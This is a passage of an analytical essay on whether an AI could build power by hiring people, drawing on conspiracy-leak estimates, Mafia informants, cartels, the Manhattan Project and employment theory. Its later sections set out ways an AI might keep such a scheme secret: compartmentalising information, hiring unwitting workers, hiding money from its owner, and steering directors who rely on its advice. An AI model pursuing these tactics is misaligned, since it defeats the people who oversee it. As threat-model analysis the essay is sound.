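The headcounts push the estimate in the opposite direction. Robbins (2017) notes in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that the figure for PRISM includes the NSA's entire workforce, although perhaps only hundreds or even tens of people knew about the programme. If 300 people knew, *p* would be 100 times higher, at about 0.04% a year. Grimes accepted that his headcounts were probably too high. He chose them deliberately, because assuming a larger group lowers the estimated chance that each member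 will leak.

How long a secret lasted is also debatable. Grimes dated the Tuskegee secret from 1947, when penicillin was available and the officials withheld it. Hagen argues that the study was unethical from its beginning in 1932, because the officials hid the men's diagnosis from them, so the secret lasted 40 years rather than 25. That would lower the estimate from 4.2 to about 2.6 in a million, a small difference compared with the 60-fold gap between the FBI case and the others.

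Hagen also argues that if thousands of people could hide the Tuskegee study for 40 years, other large groups could keep secrets for as long. But even Grimes's formula gives a group of that size about a one-in-three chance of keeping a secret for 40 years, so one such case doesn't refute the formula. The study was also hardly a well-kept secret, because the researchers published their results in medical journals and kept the truth mainly from the patients.

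Two of the three secrets belonged to the NSA and the FBI, which screen their staff and can have them prosecuted for leaking. A principal that finds strangers on a labour platform can't do either, so its *p* may be much higher than any of the three estimates.

### Leaks that nobody acts on

Grimes's own examples suggest that a single leak is not enough to end a conspiracy, though he assumed it was. Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, said in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to huge amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm. Hagen notes that little happened until Edward Snowden produced documents in 2013.

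Early attempts to expose the Tuskegee study also failed. Peter Buxtun, the health official who exposed it in 1972, had tried several times before. A group of African American professionals had written an editorial about the study and sent it to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, without result.

A hired person with a strange story about an anonymous employer could have the same trouble getting attention. The police might dismiss one report of a stranger who paid for photographs of a warehouse, but take a second one seriously. Suppose each worker has a 2% chance of making such a report within a year, and that investigators need two reports to see the pattern. With ten workers, the chance of at least two reports is only 1.6%. With 50 workers it is 26%, about 16 times as high, although the pattern will only be noticed if somebody compares the reports.

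Some secrets also don't need to last. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady's point that a conspiracy can succeed and come out afterwards. People who plan an arson attack need secrecy until the building burns, and after that they may care only about staying out of prison. An AI that needed people to maintain its servers for years would face many more chances of a leak.

### Who talks, and why?

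A single value of *p* combines several different risks. One is that a worker leaks something by accident, for example by sending a photograph to the wrong group chat or leaving a parcel on a train. Higher pay does little to prevent this, since even someone determined to keep the secret can make a mistake. Adding people also adds messages, meetings and deliveries, which create more chances for mistakes.

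People may also leak out of conscience, which seems to have played a large part in the three scandals that Grimes studied. But as the philosopher M Dentith noted in a critique that Hagen discusses, none of the people who exposed those scandals had taken part in the wrongdoing. Snowden, Buxtun and the FBI scientist Frederic Whitehurst all worked near the people responsible and discovered what they were doing. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997 before he exposed the problem publicly. A later official review found that at least 26 of the FBI's 28 hair analysts had given misleading testimony.

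A principal can try to hire people who don't mind what it asks of them, and the laboratory markets suggest it could often find them. But it can't choose their flatmates, partners and colleagues, who may also find out, so the *N* in the formula should include them. Hagen thinks the number of people able to find out matters more than the size of the institution, but admits that number seems almost impossible to measure.

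Workers hired for wages may also talk if they aren't paid, because they no longer have their main reason to protect the principal and now have a reason to hurt it. Unpaid workers don't always turn on the principal. Jake Reeves, for example, stayed in touch with Dylan Earl after the Leyton fire even though he hadn't been paid. A principal can reduce the danger by paying promptly, but one frozen wallet would leave a whole group of workers unpaid on the same day.

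That is one way leaks can depend on each other. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper that uses the corrected version of Grimes's formula, describes the process as memoryless, meaning that the chance of a leak next month is the same whatever happened last month. That assumption may be reasonable for accidental leaks, but not after the police have made an arrest.

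### The arrest and the deal

The Sicilian Mafia was famous for *omertà*, its code of silence. In the late 1960s, when prosecutors had no informants from inside the organisation, an Italian court acquitted all 64 defendants in a trial over a Mafia war in Corleone. Another trial of 114 defendants ended with only ten convictions.

Then two members, Tommaso Buscetta and Salvatore Contorno, agreed to talk. According to *Accomplice-Witness and Organized Crime* (Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues, 2013), they supplied most of the crucial evidence for a trial in Palermo that ended in 1987 with 360 of the 474 defendants convicted. Two informants therefore badly damaged an organisation that had kept hundreds of members silent.

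In 1991 Italy passed a law that increased penalties for Mafia members but offered full or partial amnesty to those who gave useful information. A separate programme protected informants who were in danger. Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues write in *Accomplice-Witnesses, Organized Crime and Corruption* that the state also offered them economic benefits. More than a thousand *mafiosi* have since cooperated, and 833 former accomplices were in the protection programme in 2008.

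Mafia murders rose until 1991, when police recorded 719, and then fell to 119 in 2007. Killings in regions with little organised crime did not follow this pattern. Acconcia and colleagues also compared prosecutions for belonging to a mafia with prosecutions for belonging to an ordinary criminal gang, whose members couldn't get the same deal. They divided the number of prosecutions by the number of crimes police reported. In the four regions where mafias were strongest, this ratio grew by 0.116 a year for mafias and 0.029 a year for other gangs between 1993 and 2005.

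The comparison supports the view that informants helped prosecutors, but it can't show how much. Province-level data begin only in 1993, after the law had changed. The government may also have put more police and prosecutors onto Mafia cases at the same time, or introduced the deals because it had noticed that members were already willing to defect. Acconcia and colleagues also found that a higher average number of informants in the programme between 1995 and 2005 went with more arrests of bosses over the same period, with both numbers measured relative to the number of people prosecuted. This is consistent with low-ranking members giving up their superiors, though very few data were available.

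Mafia accomplices rarely talked before they were under investigation, and several of the most powerful bosses never talked, even when they faced multiple life sentences. The formula assumes a constant yearly risk, so it fits the Mafia badly. A member might keep quiet for 20 years and then inform on everyone he knows in the week after his arrest.

### Why larger groups have leakier members

A deal with prosecutors becomes more attractive as the number of possible informants grows. Suppose police arrest a courier who worked for a smuggling gang. If nobody talks, he has a 20% chance of a five-year sentence, or one year on average. If another member talks, the courier will get five years. If he talks now, he will get two.

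Let *q* be the chance that at least one of the others talks. If he keeps quiet, his average sentence is 5*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q* years. That is more than the two years he would get for talking if *q* is above 25%. If each of the others has a 5% chance of talking, *q* is 23% with five others and 26% with six. So he is better off keeping quiet in a gang of six, including him, but talking in a gang of seven.

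The other members can make the same calculation, and the fear that someone else will talk gives each of them another reason to do so. Acconcia and colleagues get a similar result from a mathematical model of a boss with one or two subordinates. Each subordinate is more willing to talk when there are two, because he fears the other will talk first.

Adding people to a scheme raises *N*, the number who could expose it, and can also raise *p*, each person's chance of exposing it within a year. If a scheme grows from five people to 50 and *p* stays at 1%, its chance of lasting a year falls from 95% to 61%. If *p* also doubles to 2%, the chance falls to 36%.

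Competition authorities use the same fear against companies that secretly fix prices. In the United States and the European Union, the first company in a cartel to confess can escape punishment, while those that confess later get less leniency or none. A manager who trusts her competitors may still want to confess if she thinks one of their lawyers is already writing to the authorities.

### Who knew whom in a price-fixing ring

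Two schemes with the same number of people can carry different risks, depending on who deals with whom. Some of the best evidence comes from American makers of heavy electrical equipment, who secretly fixed prices in the 1950s. The case involved 40 manufacturers and more than 20 product lines. Geis writes in *White Collar Crime* that the defendants included vice-presidents of General Electric and Westinghouse, the industry's two largest companies. In February 1961 a judge jailed seven executives, gave another 23 suspended sentences and fined the companies nearly $2 million, according to Reason's *The Great Electrical Equipment Conspiracy*.

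Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner's 1993 study, which OpenScienceASAP's *Review of "The Social Organization of Conspiracy"* summarises, reconstructed the contacts within three of the price-fixing rings. Switchgear and transformers were fairly standard products, and the people fixing their prices worked through a decentralised network, with one level of managers meeting and another kept at a distance. Turbines were more complicated, so the people fixing their prices had to exchange more information, and they did so through a more centralised network.

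Direct contact with many other conspirators was the strongest predictor of a guilty verdict, followed by taking part in a decentralised ring. Middle managers were also at greater risk, as were top executives in the centralised turbine ring. Direct contact plausibly mattered because each person someone has dealt with is a potential witness against them. However, a conviction isn't the same as a leak, and three rings in one industry are too few to show that centralised groups are generally safer.

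A group can also protect itself by limiting contacts. Twenty people can form 190 pairs, but they need only 19 links if one of them passes messages to all the others. In *How a cartel operates*, Ponce and Roldán (2017) reconstructed contacts among companies that fixed the price of graphite electrodes. They found only a small share of the possible links, and think the organisers may have limited contact for safety. The disadvantage of relying on one messenger is that this person can identify everyone.

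### Outbidding the principal

People who join a scheme for money can also be paid to leave it. Suppose a principal pays a warehouse worker $1,000 a month, partly to keep quiet. If the worker values each month's pay at 0.9 times the previous month's, the future payments are worth $9,000 to him under the relational-contract formula. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays people who report serious financial crimes 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, so the reward is at least $100,000 if it collects the full amount. To match a $100,000 reward, the principal would have to pay the worker about $11,100 a month.

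With 20 such workers, the principal would have to pay each of them that amount, about $222,000 a month in total, because it doesn't know which of them the reward will tempt. The authorities need to pay only one. Silence, like the planning decision, has to be unanimous, because any one person can ruin the deal.

Someone who reports a crime he committed risks prison and retaliation from his former associates. Leniency removes much of the first risk and a protection programme reduces the second, so together they can make even a small reward effective. A worker who has done nothing illegal doesn't need leniency. If he reports the principal, he may lose only future work and an afternoon at a police station.

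Loyalty can keep people silent when pay would not. Only 95 of the 833 former accomplices in Italy's protection programme came from the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia. It recruits largely within families, so an informant may have to testify against his own brothers. These numbers alone don't show that its members were less likely to talk, since the three largest mafias probably differ in size. But Acconcia and colleagues conclude from their model that when a group is this close-knit, the state may need to pay rewards rather than only reduce sentences.

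*Conspiracy Theory* (2002), an article on American conspiracy law, argues that groups develop a shared identity that makes members loyal, sometimes against their own interests. People whom an AI hires separately over the internet would have little chance to develop a shared identity. If the AI introduced them to each other to build loyalty, each of them could also identify more people if they became informants.

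Leniency for informants can make people more willing to inform, but it can also make them cheaper for a principal to hire, because someone who knows he can avoid a long sentence by talking has less to fear from joining. Acconcia and colleagues argue that a well-designed programme still reduces crime overall, because the boss runs a greater risk of prison.

### A secret with more than 100,000 workers

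The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, seems to contradict the idea that secrets involving many people get out quickly. More than 100,000 people worked on it at its peak, yet most of the world learned of it only when the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, about three years after the project began.

The Manhattan Project's managers limited what each worker knew. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for example, young women adjusted dials on machines that separated uranium, without being told what the machines were for. Most workers could have described their factory or laboratory routine, but didn't know it was for a bomb. Far fewer people could therefore have revealed the project's aim than worked on it.

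Even if one counts 100,000 people, Grimes's lowest estimate of *p* gives the secret slightly more than a one-in-three chance of lasting three years, so its survival isn't strong evidence against his formula. It was also easier to keep than most secrets, because the workers were supporting their country in a war, guards controlled the main sites, and the government asked newspapers not to write about atomic research.

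The secret still leaked to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, separately passed on information about the bomb, as did the machinist David Greenglass. When President Truman hinted to Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin already knew about the project.

Dividing up the work couldn't prevent Fuchs and Hall from leaking to the Soviet government, because somebody had to understand the bomb in order to design it. They acted mainly from political conviction, so a pay rise wouldn't have stopped them. The American government didn't know about the leaks while they were happening, because the Soviet government had good reason to keep its sources secret. Fuchs didn't confess until 1950. An employer who sees no leak therefore has only weak evidence that nobody has talked.

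Fletcher Prouty, a liaison between the American military and the CIA in the early 1960s, described a similar approach in secret operations. According to Hagen, Prouty said planners kept information in separate compartments, partly to limit the damage from any single leak. Prouty also distinguished professional secret-keepers from talkative political staff. An AI could divide up information this way much more easily than it could recruit professional secret-keepers.

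### If only the planner knows the aim

A human organiser usually needs a few people who understand the plan. At Los Alamos, these included spies such as Klaus Fuchs. An AI with enough expertise might do the design work itself and give each hired person one limited job. Perhaps no human would then know its aim, so nobody could leak it as Fuchs leaked the bomb's design.

Workers who don't know the scheme's aim would be less likely to expose it, but they could still notice that something is odd. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance per year of exposing the scheme, one-tenth of the 1% for somebody who knows the plan. The principal could then hire fifty unwitting workers at the same risk as five people who know the plan, with a 95% chance of the scheme staying secret for a year. With 500 unwitting workers, that chance would fall to 61%.

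Having an AI in charge instead of a human boss would change what the police could gain from an arrest. A Mafia soldier could identify his boss, who could go to prison. A courier who works for an AI might have only the name of an online account and a record of payments, so offering him a deal would achieve less. The AI can't go to prison or receive a reduced sentence for testifying, and it won't get drunk and tell a friend what it has done.

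But somebody has to run the AI on a computer. If the computer belongs to a company, its staff may be able to read the AI's instructions, messages and plans. Like the colleagues who exposed the Tuskegee study and the FBI's forensic work, they never agreed to take part and nobody paid them to keep quiet. The AI's owner could also become an informant, as could anyone who notices unusual spending on the account.

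An AI that passes all the messages would be like the hub of the turbine ring, with each worker connected only to the centre. This limits what any one worker can reveal, but it keeps information about the whole scheme in one place. Buscetta had to rely on his memory of names and meetings, which defence lawyers could challenge. An AI that coordinates hundreds of people over several months would probably need written notes of whom it had hired, what they had done and why. Anyone who obtained those notes would learn more than all the workers together could tell them.

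## How much power could hired labour add up to?

One courier delivering one parcel gives an AI very little power, but a few hundred people working full time could run a factory. An AI could most easily assemble such a workforce through ordinary lawful employment, because the work needs no secrecy and workers can sue for unpaid wages if a company backs the AI, as Andon Labs backs Luna.

### What an employer buys

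*A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (Simon, 1951) contrasts employment with buying a specific service. A customer who pays a decorator to paint a door green can't then tell him to mend the fence. An employee, however, agrees to a wage before knowing exactly what the employer will ask for, so the employer is buying authority, the right to choose the task later.

Simon's model shows when this arrangement makes sense. Suppose an AI that runs a bookshop needs an assistant on Saturday. It doesn't know whether there will be a delivery to unpack or a crowd to serve, and the two are equally likely. The task that turns out to be needed is worth $150 to the shop and the other only $50. Unpacking costs the assistant $80 in time and effort, and serving costs him $90.

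If the AI fixes the task in advance, it will choose the right one half the time, so the work is worth $100 on average. Paying $80 for unpacking leaves the AI $20, and paying $90 for serving leaves it $10. But if it pays the assistant $90 to do whichever task the AI chooses on the day, it gets work worth $150 and keeps $60. The assistant agrees because $90 covers even the task he likes less.

Employment therefore suits an employer who can't predict what it will need and a worker who doesn't much mind which tasks they are given. Labour platforms make employment less necessary, because an AI could wait until it knows what it needs and then post that exact job, though it might find nobody free.

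Simon's worker accepts orders only within a range. *Formal and Real Authority*, a later economics paper about who really makes the decisions in an organisation, quotes Simon's term for this range, the worker's "area of acceptance". The bookshop assistant's range might include sweeping the floor but not lying to a tax inspector. If he would need $400 to make up for the risk and guilt of lying, he would want far more than $90 for a Saturday on which the AI might order him to do it, so the AI does better to leave that order out of the deal.

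An AI with 200 employees hired for lawful work can't simply order them to break the law. It has to make each of them a new offer, which they may refuse or report. An employer can sometimes gradually widen the range of tasks people will accept, as the payers behind the Russian sabotage did. But an employee with a steady job has more to lose than most of those recruits did.

### What $10 million buys

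At $25 an hour, $10 million pays for 400,000 hours of work. A full-time year is about 2,000 hours, so that is enough to employ 200 people for a year. The European Union generally classes a firm of that size as small or medium-sized. Walmart employs about 2.1 million people, more than 10,000 times as many.

Wages are only part of the cost. Each of the first four rows in the table adds an expense to the row above it. These expenses are invented but fairly ordinary.

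| What the budget has to cover | Cost per useful hour | Full-time years for $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Wages only | $25.00 | 200 |
| Payroll taxes and fees of 20% | $30.00 | 167 |
| One supervisor at $40 an hour for every ten workers | $34.00 | 147 |
| A fifth of the work fails | $42.50 | 118 |
| Risky work, with double the wage and half the work failing | $128.00 | 39 |

The last row is probably optimistic for serious crime. Poor checks can more than double what an employer has to pay, as they did for the holiday flat, and an employer can't safely advertise for 39 people to commit crimes. Secrecy is also harder with more people. If each person had a 1% yearly risk of exposing an illegal plan, a plan known to 200 people would have only a 13% chance of staying secret for a year.

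However, who is hired matters more than how many. The $10 million that would pay 200 shop assistants would have paid for Montesinos's majority in Peru's Congress for almost three years, at the prices he could get.

### Rich people can already do this

Somebody with $1 billion could pay 20,000 people $50,000 each for a year. The world has about 3,000 billionaires, and plenty of companies employ more than 20,000 people. Many of these billionaires and companies influence laws or own newspapers, but none controls society. Their employees go home at the end of a shift and can vote for a party that wants to tax their employer more heavily.

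Elections show how hard it can be to turn money into power. Michael Bloomberg spent about $1 billion of his own money on the 2020 Democratic presidential primaries and won only American Samoa. Winning candidates often spend more than losers, but donors also prefer to give to likely winners. To separate the two effects, the economist Steven Levitt compared American congressional races in which the same two candidates had met more than once. He found in 1994 that spending made very little difference to the results.

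The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reported in 2018 on 49 field experiments in American campaigns. Their best estimate was that contacting voters and advertising to them had no effect, on average, on their choice of candidate in general elections. Campaigns had more success in primaries and votes on single issues, where people can't rely on party labels. An AI that spent its $10 million on canvassers might change very few votes in a presidential election, but more in an obscure local referendum.

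Money can still buy influence without changing many votes. Elon Musk spent more than $250 million supporting Donald Trump's 2024 campaign and then got a prominent role in cutting government spending. The money probably doesn't fully explain his getting the role, since he was already one of the most famous businessmen in the world. An anonymous AI couldn't seek a government role after spending the same amount.

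The comparison with billionaires is limited because most of them don't want to overthrow the society that protects their property, and they disagree with each other. Their failure to take control shows that wealth doesn't automatically bring control, but it is weaker evidence of what someone with the same money and a fixed plan to take power could do.

### Other people and other AIs can pay too

An AI that spends money to gain power will face opponents who also have money. A rival can offer the AI's workers higher wages, and a government can fine the AI or reward workers who report it. Other AI systems could help these opponents, for instance by searching job advertisements for signs that they come from the same employer.

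The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, makes a broader version of this argument in *The bullseye framework* (2023). titotal points out that humans are general intelligences too, and none of the eight billion alive can take over the world. An AI trying to do so would need more than intelligence, because it would have to complete several very difficult steps while people tried to stop it. If there were 1,000 equally powerful safe AIs for every rogue one, making all of them more intelligent wouldn't help the rogue.

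titotal also expects AI systems to keep serious flaws in areas their designers didn't care about, much as the chess champion Bobby Fischer believed wild conspiracy theories without playing worse chess. On this view, taking over the world is an unusual task that nobody trains an AI to do, so the flaws that affect it would remain.

One commenter replied that people will want AI systems to run multinational corporations. That work involves planning, managing large organisations and getting people to serve the AI's goals, all of which would also help it gain power. The reply is convincing about hiring, because a company selling AI managers would try to fix faults like Luna's failure to deal with a late employee. titotal's argument about rivals withstands the reply better, because it doesn't depend on AI systems staying bad at anything.

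The essay also suggests that the best AI systems may be teams of specialists under an AI manager, which needn't be cleverer than the specialists. People could then replace a rebellious manager and lose little. They would also lose little by replacing an AI that relies on hired accountants, engineers and lawyers for skilled work, because those experts could do the same work for another employer.

### Limits that money may not remove

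The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for doubt in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Somebody has to turn a model into a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws often have to change. Each step gives people a chance to decide what the AI may do.

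Their example is air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology although the costs are obvious. Better equipment exists, but many institutions would have to agree to change at the same time, and hiring 200 more people wouldn't make them agree.

According to a summary of an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Kapoor holds that even capable systems have no power in the real world until people and institutions make certain choices. This is a good objection to the idea that intelligence alone brings power, but it applies less to an AI with money, because people make some of those choices for pay every day. A landlord will sign a lease for the usual rent, and a contractor will connect a building to the electricity supply.

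Other decisions can't be bought this way. An AI could hire lawyers to apply for a permit, but the official who grants it isn't supposed to take money from the applicant. To get such a decision, the AI has to persuade people or bribe them, and it can no longer rely on lawful employment to avoid exposure.

### Why an AI might get further than a billionaire

A billionaire has only one mind and has to sleep, whereas the hundreds of millions of AI copies Karnofsky describes could each manage one worker and share what they learn. On Cold Takes, he also answers the argument about rivals, saying that a balance of power between many AI systems protects people only if some of those systems side with them. If the systems had different goals from humans and cooperated with each other, the important comparison would be between the total number and resources of AIs and those of humans.

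No experiment can yet show whether AI systems would cooperate on that scale. Copies of one model might cooperate more easily than strangers do, but they would also tend to share weaknesses. GPT-4 overlooked this when it planned to hand a CAPTCHA to another copy of itself. Different companies' systems might compete instead. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario in which a leading AI company has two rivals only a month behind. So small a lead would leave an AI little time to build up a workforce before it met an equal.

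AI could make management cheaper, since software can already send instructions, read reports and arrange shifts for very little money. But most of the budget in the table goes on wages. If an AI replaced all the human supervisors at no cost, the fourth row would rise from 118 full-time years to 133. If it also prevented every failure, the total would reach 167, the most the budget could buy without paying people less. AI management would help more with speed, since an instruction wouldn't have to pass through several layers of managers before it reached 10,000 people.

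An AI might also be more patient than a human employer and save for years before acting. titotal thinks this could be a mistake, because newer and more capable AIs keep arriving. Suppose an AI's savings grow by 20% a year while the total money that AI systems control doubles every year. After five years, the AI has about 2.5 times as much money, but its share of the total has fallen by 92%. An AI that expects to fall behind may act before it is ready, which would alert people to the risk from similar AIs.

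Income from AI labour would make the biggest difference to the budget. If one copy of an AI earned $10 an hour after computing costs and found work around the clock, it would make $87,600 a year. About 114 copies would then earn $10 million a year, enough to employ 200 people indefinitely, before the added costs. Karnofsky thinks a huge population of such workers could have a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one.

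This part of the reply is mostly conjecture. Companies pay for work that AI systems do, but the money normally goes to the companies that own or run those systems. Luna, the best-documented AI shopkeeper, lost money. More capable systems will probably do better, but they would also compete with each other for customers. If millions of copies offered the same translation service, its price would fall towards the cost of running them, and the $10 profit would shrink.

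There is much better evidence that owners will give AI systems money and staff without being tricked or bribed, as Andon Labs did with its shop and café. Karnofsky expects this to spread because it is profitable, until AI systems take part in high-level decisions throughout the economy. How far owners will go is uncertain.

### Whose power is it?

Luna would lose its power over its staff if Andon Labs cancelled the card. The company legally employs them, so they would presumably follow its instructions over Luna's. Hiring let Luna use the company's money and permission to set up a working shop, but gave it little power of its own.

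An AI that had earned its money and kept it out of its owner's reach would be more independent. Hiring would still only exchange one resource for another, but the exchange could be very useful. For example, an AI that couldn't lift a crate could pay a courier $40 in cryptocurrency to do it. Its wealth could also grow if its workers produced more than they cost. At a return of 20% a year, $10 million becomes $62 million after ten years. Successful businesses grow in the same way, and as they grow they attract competitors, tax inspectors and journalists.

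An AI might gain more from an organisation that already exists. *Formal and Real Authority* distinguishes the right to decide from actual control over decisions. A boss who knows the facts chooses the project she prefers, but a poorly informed one may do best to approve whatever her subordinate proposes. The subordinate then has real authority, although the boss can still say no.

An AI could be that subordinate. Suppose the directors of a company with 10,000 employees get all their information about its warehouses from an AI, and have learned that its recommendations usually make money. They may approve its plans without looking closely, even one that serves the AI's own aims. The AI would then direct 50 times as many people as $10 million could hire for a year, and the company would pay their wages. The directors could take that power back by refusing a recommendation, but they would need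 another source of information to learn that something was wrong.
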